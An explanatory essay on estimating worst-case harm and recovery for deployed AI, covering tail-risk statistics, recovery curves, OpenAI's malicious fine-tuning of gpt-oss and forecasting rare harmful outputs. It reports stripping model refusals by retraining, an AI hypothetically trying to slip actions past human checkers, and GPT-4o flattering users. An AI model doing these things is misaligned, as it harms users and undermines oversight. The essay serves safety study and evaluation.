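# Measuring worst-case harm and recovery capacity in deployed AI systems

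## What a worst case is, and how harm and recovery are measured

A deployed AI system is one that people rely on outside the laboratory that built it, such as a chatbot, an agent that writes and runs code, or a fleet of driverless cars. Its worst case is the most harmful outcome it could produce within stated limits. Its recovery capacity is how fast and how completely people can restore function, data or trust after it fails. Developers estimate worst cases before they release a model, and insurers do so before they sell a policy. Governments need estimates of both harm and recovery when they decide what to forbid and what to prepare for. Most of the methods for making these estimates come from nuclear engineering, banking, insurance and earthquake engineering. They are older than modern AI and only partly fit it.

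### Hazard, severity and the loss distribution

Much of the vocabulary comes from an argument about nuclear reactors. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) distinguished a hazard, which is a source of danger, from a risk, which also includes the chance that the danger turns into damage. The ocean is a hazard, and crossing it carries a great risk in a rowboat but a small one in a liner. Similarly, an AI agent's ability to delete files is a hazard, and the risk depends on which files it can reach and whether they are backed up.

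For Kaplan and Garrick, a risk analysis answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Severity is the size of the consequences once the harm has happened, and it can be measured in deaths, injuries, money, lost data or lost service. Kaplan and Garrick objected to the common formula "risk is probability times consequence" because one certain death and a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths give the same product, though few people would call them the same risk. They preferred a curve showing, for every size of damage, the probability of damage at least that large. The loss distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible size of loss over a period, contains the same information. Its tail is the part with the rare, very large losses.

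Here is an invented loss distribution for one year of an AI service, laid out as 1,000 equally likely ways the year could go.

| Loss in the year (millions of dollars) | Outcomes out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 900 |
| 1 | 80 |
| 10 | 15 |
| 100 | 4 |
| 5,000 | 1 |

The mean loss is 5.63 million dollars, and a single outcome contributes 5 million of that. The 99th percentile is 10 million, which means the loss is no larger than that in 99% of outcomes. Expected shortfall is the average loss across a stated share of outcomes, counted from the worst, such as the worst 1%. Here the worst 1% is ten outcomes, and their average loss is (5,000 + 4 × 100 + 5 × 10) / 10, or 545 million. The maximum is 5,000 million, so four standard summaries of the same table range from under 6 million to 5 billion.

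Now make the last row ten times worse, 50,000 million instead of 5,000. The mean rises to about 51 million and the expected shortfall to 5,045 million. The 99th percentile is still 10 million. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, made this complaint about banks, which relied on a percentile under the name "value at risk". A percentile gives the *smallest* loss among the worst cases, they pointed out, and it stays the same however bad the rest of them are. (An insurer's probable maximum loss, the loss exceeded only with a small stated probability such as once in 200 years, shares the weakness.)

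Their other objection concerns adding risks together. Suppose two independent AI services each have a 0.8% chance of losing 100 million dollars in a year. The 99th percentile loss for each is zero. The chance that at least one of them has a loss is about 1.6%, so the 99th percentile loss for the pair is 100 million. An office that checked each service separately would miss this. Expected shortfall is 80 million for each service and about 101 million for the pair. That is less than the 160 million sum, as it should be when failures are independent.

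In *SHARP*, Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026) applied expected shortfall to language models. They gave 901 socially sensitive prompts to eleven models, had three language models score every answer for bias, unfairness, ethical faults and unreliability, and averaged the worst 5% of each model's scores. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had nearly the same mean score, 0.46 and 0.45, but their order flipped in the worst 5%, where they averaged 3.50 and 3.78. The paper's main table contains no pair of models with similar means and a more than twofold difference in the tail, although its summary reports such differences. The eleven models rank in the same order by mean and by tail except for that one swap, so on this evidence the choice of statistic mattered less than the summary suggests. Abhishek and colleagues also stress that the scores are not rates of harm in the world. The worst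 5% of answers to a fixed list of prompts may not resemble the worst 5% in real use.

A worst case can't always be defined as the largest possible loss. The table has a maximum only because it ends. For many kinds of catastrophe, the best-fitting model is a power law, in which the probability of a loss larger than *x* falls roughly as 1/*x*^α^ and never reaches zero, so there is no largest loss. If α is 1 or less, the mean and the expected shortfall are also infinite. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) collects estimates of α from earlier studies: 0.6 to 0.7 for losses from cyber incidents, the same range for nuclear accidents, and 0.6 to 1.5 for earthquakes. At 0.65, a loss ten times as large is only about four and a half times as rare. Each tenfold increase in size therefore adds more to the mean than the one before it, which makes the mean infinite.

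Chen and Wang accept that the world contains a finite amount of money, but they argue that the averages of real samples can keep climbing as data come in, and that an analyst who imposes a cap may get an answer that varies with the cap. A quoted maximum for this sort of loss is usually a limit that somebody chose.

All of these figures also depend on the list of scenarios being complete, and it never is. Critics of the American reactor safety study of the 1970s worried about the accidents its engineers had not thought of. Kaplan and Garrick proposed adding a row labelled "other" and asking what evidence bears on its probability. One piece of evidence is always available, which is that nothing in that row has happened yet. This is worth something for a reactor design with decades of operation, but very little for an AI model released last month.

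### A worst case depends on five choices

Engineers have long distinguished two meanings of "worst case". Haugen and Rausand, in *Risk Assessment*, define the worst-case accident as the one with the gravest consequences that is physically possible, however unlikely, and the worst *credible* accident as the gravest one that is plausible. Governments mostly plan for something like the worst credible accident. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) uses a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of a risk after planners set aside highly unlikely extremes. For a future pandemic, planners assume that half the population falls ill, though the guide notes that the true share could be higher. This approach is sensible for deciding how many masks to store, but it deliberately leaves some of the most extreme outcomes out of the official worst case.

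The worst case for an AI system has no defined value until someone specifies the version of the system, the users or attackers, the environment, the scale of use and the time period. These choices add to the difficulty of judging what is plausible.

A hypothetical agent pays a company's invoices. It can pay up to 10,000 dollars per invoice and handles 200 a day. Anyone can send it an invoice, and the money leaves immediately. If a fraudster finds wording that the agent always accepts, the company can lose at most 2 million dollars in a day. Each of the following changes is considered separately, starting from that figure.

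- **Version.** An update raises the limit per invoice to 50,000 dollars. The worst case becomes 10 million.
- **Users or attackers.** Only ten approved suppliers can reach the agent, with two invoices a day each. It falls to 200,000.
- **Surroundings.** The bank freezes the account after 500,000 dollars of payments in a day. The worst case is 500,000, though the agent is exactly the same.
- **Scale of use.** A thousand companies run the same agent and the same wording works on all of them. The worst case is 2 billion.
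- **Period.** Nobody looks at the accounts for five working days. It is 10 million.

The answers differ by a factor of ten thousand, although only the change of version altered the agent itself. A developer who tests a model in isolation has specified only the version and perhaps the attackers. The customer's bank may affect the worst case more than the developer does.

These choices are hard to keep fixed for AI systems. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) compares an AI model with a power grid. An engineer can split the grid into generators, lines and breakers, look up how often each part fails, and combine the rates, but a neural network does not divide into parts like this. Developers also keep changing it through further training and new releases, and the system can fail in ways nobody anticipated. The paper therefore asks assessors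 to estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and to record their assumptions. The bands are coarse, but the recorded assumptions let anyone revise the estimate when one of them changes.

Choosing the period over which to assess a risk is a similar problem, even without AI. The British register assesses accidents and natural hazards over five years but malicious acts over only two, because malicious threats can change much more quickly. The guide classes the evolving impact of AI as a "chronic" risk, one that builds up over many years, and the government assesses chronic risks by a separate method.

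### When to reason from the worst case

Most engineering does not start from the worst case, and for good reason. Quicksort, a method for sorting lists, is a standard example from computer science. It needs on the order of a trillion steps to sort an unlucky list of a million items, but only a few tens of millions for a typical one. Programmers use it anyway because unlucky lists hardly ever occur. Anyone who wants to start from the worst case for AI has to explain why the same reasoning doesn't apply.

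One reason to measure rare failures is that an opponent may be looking for them. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021), AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris imagines ten clever people checking the proposals of an AI that is trying to slip something past them. Even if only a tiny share of its possible actions are disastrous, that should not reassure them, because the AI is looking for those actions. Human attackers also search for rare failures. If a filter stops 999 of every 1,000 attempts to misuse a chatbot, its average performance is excellent, but someone who makes 5,000 independent attempts has a better than 99% chance of getting through at least once, and can then reuse whatever worked.

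Large-scale use can lead to similar harm even without an adversary. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in a million queries, a test of 1,000 queries has about a 0.1% chance of catching it. A service that handles 100 million queries a day will produce about 100 such answers daily. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that many harmful outputs are rare in any one sample from a model that seems safe but likely to occur at the scale of deployment.

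Averages are also a poor measure of harm that nobody can undo. In an average, good days offset bad ones, which works for a shop's takings but not when a bad day kills people or destroys the only copy of a record. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) cites nuclear regulation as the model here. Regulators require several independent layers of protection and repeated audits of the assumptions behind the safety case, rather than judging a reactor by its expected outcome.

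Shlegeris's essay is most useful for identifying cases where worst-case reasoning doesn't apply. He noticed he had been confusing two arguments, one about misaligned AIs and one about training. A misaligned AI, one whose aims conflict with those of its developers, may work against the people checking it, but the training process that produced it is a search procedure and works against no one. If half the models the search could find are safe, the chance of getting a safe one is about half. The risk from training therefore depends on how common bad models are, and the existence of one bad model proves little.

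Shlegeris also describes people who assume the worst without believing it. Cryptographers design for an eavesdropper who reads every message, because a method that is secure against that eavesdropper is also secure against weaker ones. People who argue about worst cases are often answering different questions. Mary Phuong, whom he credits in the essay, distinguishes two: when to expect that things will go badly, and when to spend effort on the scenarios where they do.

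*The Alignment Trap* (2025) makes the much broader argument that highly capable AI systems with the wrong aims inherently seek out edge cases, so every deployment becomes a worst case and the Quicksort defence fails. This conclusion follows for a system that already has the wrong aims and can act on them, but not for one that merely makes mistakes. Assessors usually do not know which kind of system they are assessing.

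*Low stakes alignment* (2021), by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, makes the strongest argument for relying on averages. Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so that only average behaviour over a long stretch counts. Let ρ be the most damage a single decision can do, and let *k* be the number of decisions the system makes before its developers can retrain it on what went wrong. The product ρ*k* is the most damage the system can do before it is corrected. If a bad decision costs at most 100 dollars and retraining takes 10,000 decisions, ρ*k* is a million dollars. When ρ*k* is small compared with everything at stake, developers can let the system meet new situations, make errors and learn from them. Christiano's target is a total shortfall, compared with a well-behaved system, that grows no faster than ρ*k* times the square root of the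 number of decisions, so the shortfall per decision shrinks over time.

As Christiano says, the mathematics behind this holds for simpler learning problems than neural networks. For neural networks, the argument is heuristic. He adds that a low-stakes world could still go wrong through many small steps that nobody understands. Even so, the argument gives a usable test for when to rely on averages. They are good enough where single errors do little harm and correction is fast, and an operator can sometimes create those conditions with a spending limit or a delay.

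Kaplan and Garrick give another reason for restraint. An incomplete list of scenarios could not settle whether to build reactors, as critics of the reactor study thought it did when they concluded that nobody should, because the alternatives would have their own unlisted scenarios. Similarly, an incomplete list cannot settle whether to withhold an AI system from a hospital that is short of doctors.

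### The recovery curve

Christiano's test depends on the speed of correction, so applying it requires a way to measure that speed. Emergency planners already report recovery alongside severity. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* describes a scenario from the new British register in which an attacker disables a water company's control systems. The scenario has a likelihood of 5 to 25% and a recovery time of several months. That recovery time leaves out a good deal, such as how much water flows in the meantime.

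To measure harm and recovery, earthquake engineer Michel Bruneau and colleagues proposed in 2003 plotting the quality of a community's infrastructure against time. The line stays level until the earthquake strikes, then drops, and climbs as repairs proceed. *Do we practice what we preach?* (2024), a review of how researchers measure resilience, finds that such curves are the most popular way to present the outcome of a disruption in research on infrastructure protection.

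Three measurements come straight off the curve. The depth of the drop is the gap between normal function and the lowest point, and what remains at that point shows the system's absorption, the function it keeps when a failure strikes. Recovery time runs from the start of the failure to restored function, including the time people take to notice. (Some researchers start the clock later. *Causal resilience curves* (2023), a study of metro disruptions, counts from the lowest point.) The area lost combines depth and time. With *N*(*t*) for normal function and *Q*(*t*) for actual function, from the start of the failure at *t*₀ to full recovery at *t*₁, it is

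$$\text{area lost} = \int_{t_0}^{t_1} \left[ N(t) - Q(t) \right] dt$$

Suppose an AI system that processes insurance claims normally handles 1,000 cases an hour. Its rate falls to 400 for five hours, then recovers steadily over the next five. In the first five hours it loses 600 × 5 = 3,000 cases. During the recovery the hourly shortfall shrinks from 600 to zero, averaging 300, so it loses another 300 × 5 = 1,500, for a total of 4,500. A booking system with the same normal rate that falls to zero for two hours and then recovers immediately loses 2,000 cases.

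| | Claims system | Booking system |
|---|---|---|
| Depth of the drop | 60% | 100% |
| Recovery time | 10 hours | 2 hours |
| Area lost | 4,500 cases | 2,000 cases |

The booking system's failure was worse by depth, and the claims system's was worse by time and area. Which measure matters more depends on the kind of case. For insurance claims that can wait until tomorrow, the area is probably the right figure. For emergency calls, two hours at zero may be far worse than ten hours at reduced strength. The area alone would not show that difference. *6G Resilience* (2025), a white paper on future mobile networks, gives an example of two quite different recoveries with the same area-based score.

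Some researchers prefer a ratio. *Resilience Analysis Through Automated Stage Identification and Quantitative Assessment* (2026) includes a measure for which a value close to 1 means that a system kept up its performance well. Dividing the work done by the work normally due gives the claims system a score of 0.55 and the booking system 0.8 over ten hours, but 0.4 and zero over the first two hours. Because the ratio depends on the time window, anyone who quotes it has to give the window as well.

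The baseline for "normal" performance needs to be chosen with the same care. If the claims office's human staff handled 700 cases an hour before the AI system arrived, the shortfall from the failure is only 1,875 cases when measured against that older rate. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) faces the same problem in measuring people rather than machines. It plots how well people perform tasks, including chess, when the AI helping them becomes unreliable, and it checks how much the results depend on the baseline. It counts a person as recovered at 90% of earlier performance, but this threshold is only descriptive because just ten trials followed the change.

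With AI, the vertical axis is the part most likely to mislead. A conventional service usually stops responding when it fails, but an AI service can keep answering every request promptly and wrongly. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), which deals with financial firms, calls this a grey failure and considers it the normal way for AI to fail. If the claims system handles all 1,000 cases an hour but decides 300 of them wrongly, its measured availability stays at 100% while the company loses 300 cases an hour until someone checks. *Q*(*t*) therefore has to count correct work, which requires someone to examine a sample of the output.

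The time to notice a failure can therefore make up most of the recovery time. *Compound AI System Reliability* (2026) describes a way to measure it in advance. Its researchers built a test system from six connected parts, including a search component and a language model, and deliberately damaged it in 23 ways. In one, they silently replaced the model that turns text into numbers for searching, a fault that may not produce an error message. They ran each scenario 100 times with and without each candidate safeguard, and recorded the time to detection, the time to repair, the share of current requests affected and the number of parts the failure reached.

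Harm can also persist after a service is restored. The claims system may be back at 1,000 correct cases an hour while wrongly refused customers are still waiting for their money. Engineers therefore distinguish rollback, which returns a system to an earlier saved version, from compensation, a new action that offsets an effect that has already occurred outside the system. Each kind of harm needs its own curve, and for deaths or unrecoverable data the curve never returns to its starting level.

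Each curve describes only one event. A system that recovered well from a power cut may recover badly from corrupted data, so *Do we practice what we preach?* favours using sets of curves from different disruptions to judge a system's general capacity to cope. An operator who calculates the area lost for every failure will eventually have a loss distribution, measured in cases instead of dollars. The tail of that distribution will have the least data, since the worst failure may not have happened yet.

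## Testing the most harmful version of an open-weight model: OpenAI's gpt-oss study

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. In August it released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models. Anyone can download their weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and OpenAI has no reliable way to stop people from using or sharing those copies. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast the two releases and put downloads of the larger gpt-oss model at over 3 million a month. Because a developer can't roll back a model once its weights are public, it has to estimate the worst case before release.

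Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also change it. Developers of earlier open-weight models had mostly reported how often the model refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that this tests the wrong version, because a determined attacker will retrain the model first. The team, all at OpenAI, therefore retrained gpt-oss before its release and tested the result. They called the method malicious fine-tuning, where fine-tuning means further training of a finished model. They wanted to estimate the model's capability ceiling, which is the most that an attacker of a given strength could get it to do.

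### The assumed attacker

The study assumes an attacker who is technically skilled, has good computing infrastructure, can collect specialist data and can spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing, but cannot build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. The team therefore fixed two of the choices that define a worst case, the attacker and the versions of the model the attacker could produce. It did not specify the surroundings, the scale of use or the period.

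To retrain the model, the team first rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to 0% with little loss of general ability. The team then trained it further in biology, with access to a web browser, and separately in cybersecurity, with access to a browser and a command line. OpenAI also tracks a third danger, AI that speeds up AI research, but the team left it out because gpt-oss was far from a worrying level and a little more training was unlikely to change that.

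OpenAI's internal rules define a dangerous level of capability, called "High". In biology, a model reaches this level if it gives novices meaningful help towards creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get without it. The team compared its retrained model with OpenAI o3, a closed model that the company had judged to be below High. For the biology tests, the team used a version of o3 that does not refuse requests, to simulate an attacker who gets round the safeguards. It also compared the retrained model with three open-weight models that attackers could already download: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

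### What the retrained model could do

The team ran four biology tests of its own.

| Test | What it asks for | Expert baseline | Retrained gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Long written answers about biological threats | About 20% | Above the baseline |
| Tacit Knowledge | Multiple-choice answers on know-how that is hard to look up | 80% | One point above o3 |
| ProtocolQA | The error in a laboratory protocol | 54% | Below the baseline and below o3 |
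| TroubleshootingBench | The fault in an unpublished protocol | 80th percentile of 12 biologists with PhDs | Below the baseline and below o3 |

"Expert level" means different things on different tests. The 80% for Tacit Knowledge is the score of the experts' most common answers, while the 54% for ProtocolQA is the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. Still, it is fairly clear that the model did well on written knowledge and fell short at working out what had gone wrong in an experiment.

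The results on Gryphon Free Response are the strongest evidence for the method. The released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained model scored above the expert baseline. Testing only the released version would have measured its tendency to refuse rather than its capability.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on risks from biotechnology, helped run four more tests. On average, the retrained model scored about the same as o3, so the finding that gpt-oss stays below o3 depends on OpenAI's own tests. It averaged 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with browsing. To test R1 with browsing, the team used Perplexity's research tool, which apparently runs on R1. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for these tests.

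Retraining improved the model's cybersecurity performance much less. The team used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a system to find a hidden string, and kept a professional-level set aside for the final test. The score on that set rose slightly, by less than the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. The team also tried five simulated networks that require a chain of steps, and every model, including o3, scored 0% on them without hints. Most of the failures came from poor time management, trouble using tools and abandoning promising approaches too soon, which have little to do with hacking.

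An attacker can also just try again. To estimate how much that would help, the team fitted a curve to the share of challenges that the model solves at least once in *k* attempts:

$$\text{share solved} = 1 - (1-p)^{k^{\alpha}}$$

Here *p* is the chance of success on one attempt, and α measures how independent the attempts are. If α is 1, they are fully independent, and a model with a 10% chance per attempt succeeds at least once in ten attempts 65% of the time. If α is 0.5, because the model keeps making the same mistakes, that falls to 28%. From the fitted curve, the team estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to solve 75% of the professional challenges. A well-funded attacker searching open-source code for flaws in private may be able to make that many attempts, but on someone else's live network, hundreds of failures would probably attract attention. Even this upper bound therefore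 depends on where the attacker is working, which the study otherwise leaves open.

### Capability, marginal capability and harm

Wallace and colleagues measured capability, which is what a model can do on a test, and marginal capability, which is how much more it can do than the models an attacker already has. Despite the words "worst-case" and "risks" in its title, the paper does not estimate the severity of harm to people, whether in deaths or in money.

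The study could not have estimated deaths from these tests. Converting a 3 to 5 point lead over DeepSeek R1 into a number of deaths would require knowing how many people would attempt an attack, how many would get past a step that would have stopped them without the extra help, how often attempts would succeed, and how quickly health authorities would respond. The lead might have no effect on deaths or a large one. Most of the tests are harmless stand-ins for difficult steps, and the models took them without a human partner. The study therefore doesn't directly measure uplift, the increase in an attacker's reach, speed or success, although OpenAI defines High in biology by the uplift to novices. Estimating financial losses from capability requires a further model, such as SaferAI's for cyberattacks.

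Wallace and colleagues leave the verdict on risk to a broader process inside OpenAI, which also considers threats and safeguards. They gave marginal capability more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases because so little can be done after an open release. Presumably, they reasoned that withholding a model prevents little harm if attackers can already download one just as good, even though a step that nobody can undo might seem to call for more caution.

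This reasoning works for the comparison with DeepSeek R1 but not for the one with o3. People use o3 through a service that OpenAI controls, so the company can watch for misuse and ban accounts. It can't do that when someone runs gpt-oss on a private computer. An open-weight model that only equals o3 could therefore still add to harm, so "below o3" is better read as a statement about capability alone.

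### How far to trust the ceiling

The team's results are a lower bound on what an attacker could get from gpt-oss. If OpenAI's researchers can train the model to a certain score, an attacker with the same means can get at least that far. Whether an attacker could go further depends on elicitation, the effort a tester makes to bring out the most a model can do. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that standard tests also give only a lower bound on the worst case. Malicious fine-tuning raises that bound but doesn't establish an upper limit.

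OpenAI's researchers say they used the company's most effective training methods, which few attackers could match in 2025. They also tried letting several copies of the model vote on an answer, which did not help in biology, and none of the extra techniques they tried in cybersecurity added more than four points. But they acknowledge several limitations. The training sets were small, the tools were basic, and training on more text might have helped where the model lacked knowledge. OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of certain biology data in gpt-oss's original training but not in that of o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability, and the two did about equally well in biology. This is some evidence that putting the data back might gain an attacker little.

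OpenAI asked outside assessors, including METR (2025), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, to review this work instead of repeating it, because the fine-tuning took so many resources. OpenAI wanted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days. METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI adopted nine. METR says OpenAI at least partly addressed all six urgent ones, for example by adding training material closer to ProtocolQA. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI for approval, though it reports that its conclusions did not change.

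ProtocolQA mattered because it was the only one of OpenAI's four biology tests on which o3 had not already beaten the expert baseline. An early version of the test had overstated the models' performance, so OpenAI corrected it and ran them all again. "Below o3" thus meant below a model that was itself close to OpenAI's High threshold in biology, and by July 2025 OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent as High in that category. When METR asked about the threshold, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not share them, so outsiders can see how gpt-oss scored but not how far it was from the threshold.

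METR also notes that it was not asked to consider better-resourced actors. A biology start-up, for example, might heavily retrain the model for legitimate purposes and publish the new weights. An attacker could then build on those weights without needing more than the assumed budget.

However, an attacker may need far less than a seven-figure budget to create most of the biological danger. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing the model's refusals and giving it a browser. According to Casper and colleagues, even thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They add that testers have concentrated on fine-tuning and neglected other ways of altering a model, such as merging it with another. Nobody yet knows which of these methods a thorough test has to include.

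The team retrained only gpt-oss, which is a different flaw in the comparison with other open-weight models. As they acknowledge, this understates what DeepSeek R1 and the others could do in an attacker's hands, so it makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison. If the team had retrained the other models too, those models would probably have scored higher and the lead of gpt-oss would have shrunk. The team similarly argues that most differences in the set-up favoured gpt-oss, so a rival that still beat it really was more capable. They also compared the released gpt-oss, without browsing, with the other models as downloaded, and on most biology tests at least one rival was at or near its level. I find no such reassurance about the absolute level of danger, because the team did not measure the worst case for the existing open-weight models.

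The baseline also rises with each stronger release. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 40 on some test, real danger begins at 60, and each new release beats the best available model by 3 points. The seventh release scores 61, yet every developer could truthfully have reported a small marginal increase. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well, in case a series of releases pushes the frontier to High without any single large step.

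### What developers did next

Few developers took up the method. Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported testing it with hostile fine-tuning before release. They also found no standard procedure for this testing. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, from November 2026, treats such tests as necessary before any open release.

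Some developers have changed how they release open-weight models. Thinking Machines Lab, the American company behind the Inkling models, proposes in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) to ask whether the world is ready for a model as well as whether the model is safe, and to widen access in stages. In November it applied this plan to a new model, described in its *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026). Customers could at first use and fine-tune the model only through the company's service. The company intended to publish the weights a week later, once outside safety testing was complete. Until it published them, it could still withdraw the model, which OpenAI could not do with gpt-oss after the first download.

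Meta released Muse Spark Open, an open-weight model, in October 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports extra safety training and an evaluation in which the model met the company's thresholds for release. The announcement does not mention whether Meta tested versions retrained to do harm, and it refers readers to a separate model card for detailed results. Such tests matter because Meta had judged that the original Muse Spark probably reached "high risk" in chemistry and biology before safeguards, and it released that model as a closed service with several layers of protection. Muse Spark Open is a later version, 1.2, according to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026). People who run it on their own computers can switch off any protection outside the model, and fine-tuning can weaken the protections inside it.

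### Where the baseline stands now

Open-weight models have since improved far beyond the ones in OpenAI's comparison. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two of them in the summer of 2026, on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated networks. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the better of the two, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, performs about as well as closed models released four to seven months before it. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. One of the simulated attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 did not finish it, but got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model from November 2025. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so real networks could be harder to attack.

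AISI made no special effort at elicitation and thinks it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly. It also did not need to remove many safeguards. Similarly, The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it. An attacker who starts from such a model can skip the first half of malicious fine-tuning.

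In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the next version, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the closed frontier in cybersecurity. Epoch AI used a different set of tests than AISI, so this figure does not show that the gap has widened again. In May, Epoch AI had measured an average gap of four months across all kinds of ability. The gap also depends heavily on the task. In the results that Amazon (2026) published with its own open-weight model, Ergo, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro beats OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra by 77.9 to 71.2 on one software engineering test but loses by 35.7 to 67.9 on a test of scientific work.

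A lag in months is a poor measure of what an attacker can do with the model already available. Epoch AI tested this more concretely by giving GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users. The model turned them into working one-click attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. A developer who repeated the gpt-oss comparison in December 2026 would have to use models like this as the baseline. The developer could find no substantial advance over them and still release a model that writes working browser attacks.

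## Forecasting rare harmful outputs from a small test

A chatbot that gives a particular harmful answer to one query in ten million has about a 0.1% chance of giving it in a test of 10,000 queries, but will give it about 100 times in a billion queries. A developer would need about 30 million test queries to have a 95% chance of seeing it even once. If a test of 10,000 queries produces no such answer, the developer can rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 3 in 10,000. A rate just below that would still mean nearly 300,000 harmful answers in a billion queries.

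A company that keeps its model on its own servers faces less risk from hostile retraining than OpenAI did with gpt-oss, but its model will answer far more queries than any test can include. Several research groups have looked for ways to estimate rare failures before they happen.

### Measuring near misses

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same query can get 9,999 refusals and one harmful answer. The chance that a query produces a specified harmful output is its elicitation probability. An ordinary test takes one answer per query and records a pass or a fail. A query with an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 will almost certainly pass, as will one with a probability of 1 in a trillion, although the first is much more likely to fail in later use. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the queries with higher elicitation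 probabilities to forecast failures that never appeared in the test. Most of the team worked at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

Their method starts with test queries drawn from the same source as the queries the model will get after release. The developer measures the elicitation probability *p* of each one and converts it to a score, using natural logarithms:

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

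A higher score means a higher probability. The scores are easier to work with than the probabilities, which can span dozens of orders of magnitude. Every score converts back to a probability between 0 and 1, so a forecast can't exceed 100%.

Next, the developer takes the ten highest scores and works out how rare each one is. In a test of 1,000 queries, the top score belongs to roughly the worst query in 1,000, and the tenth-highest to the worst in 100. Let *S*(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Jones and colleagues found that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of this share falls roughly in a straight line:

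$$\log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

The developer fits *a* and *b* to the ten points and extends the line. Setting the share to 1/*n* gives the score to expect from the worst query in *n*:

$$\psi_n = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}$$

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows, gives some reason to expect the straight line. The distribution of a large sample's maximum usually tends towards one of three standard shapes, and one of these, the Gumbel distribution, has a tail that is straight on this plot. Jones and colleagues give a loose argument for expecting a Gumbel distribution here, but their main evidence is that the line fits the data.

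In a hypothetical test of 1,000 queries, the most dangerous query has an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000, and the tenth most dangerous has one of 1 in 100 million. A line through just those two points has *a* ≈ −3.32 and *b* ≈ −14.28.

| Number of queries | Score of the worst query | Its elicitation probability | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.91 | 0.000001% | measured |
| 1,000 | −2.22 | 0.01% | measured |
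| 10,000 | −1.53 | 1% | forecast |
| 100,000 | −0.83 | 10% | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | −0.14 | 32% | forecast |

With these numbers, every tenfold increase in queries replaces the highest probability of a harmful answer with its square root. If the developer had sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 test queries, all the answers would almost certainly have been harmless. But the forecast is that among 100,000 queries, there will be one that produces a harmful answer a tenth of the time.

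The table shows what Jones and colleagues call worst-query risk. The same line also gives the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. In this example, 1 in 100,000 queries exceeds 10%. The line also gives aggregate risk, the chance of at least one harmful output when the model answers every query once. For 100,000 queries, aggregate risk is roughly 40% here, well above the 10% for the worst single query, because many less dangerous queries add to it.

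A line through so few points is sensitive to each of them. If the tenth most dangerous query had a probability of 1 in a million instead of 1 in 100 million, the forecast for 100,000 queries would drop from 10% to 1.7%. A riskier tenth query lowers the forecast because the scores then climb more slowly towards the top.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on queries asking how to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological agents. An AI model wrote 100,000 queries for each. The team made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of these queries and compared them with the results on 10,000 to 90,000 others. They did this for two Claude models and the base models from which Anthropic had developed them.

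The alternative forecast was log-normal, which fits a bell curve to all the scores rather than a line to the top ten. For worst-query risk, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50) for the line and 2.4 (about 250) for the bell curve. The line's average error fell from 2.0 with 100 test queries to 1.3 with 1,000. A forecast that is too low makes a system look safer than it is, and this happened 34% of the time with the line and 72% with the bell curve. For the share of queries above a threshold, the average error was about 0.8 orders of magnitude for the line and 3.7 for the bell curve.

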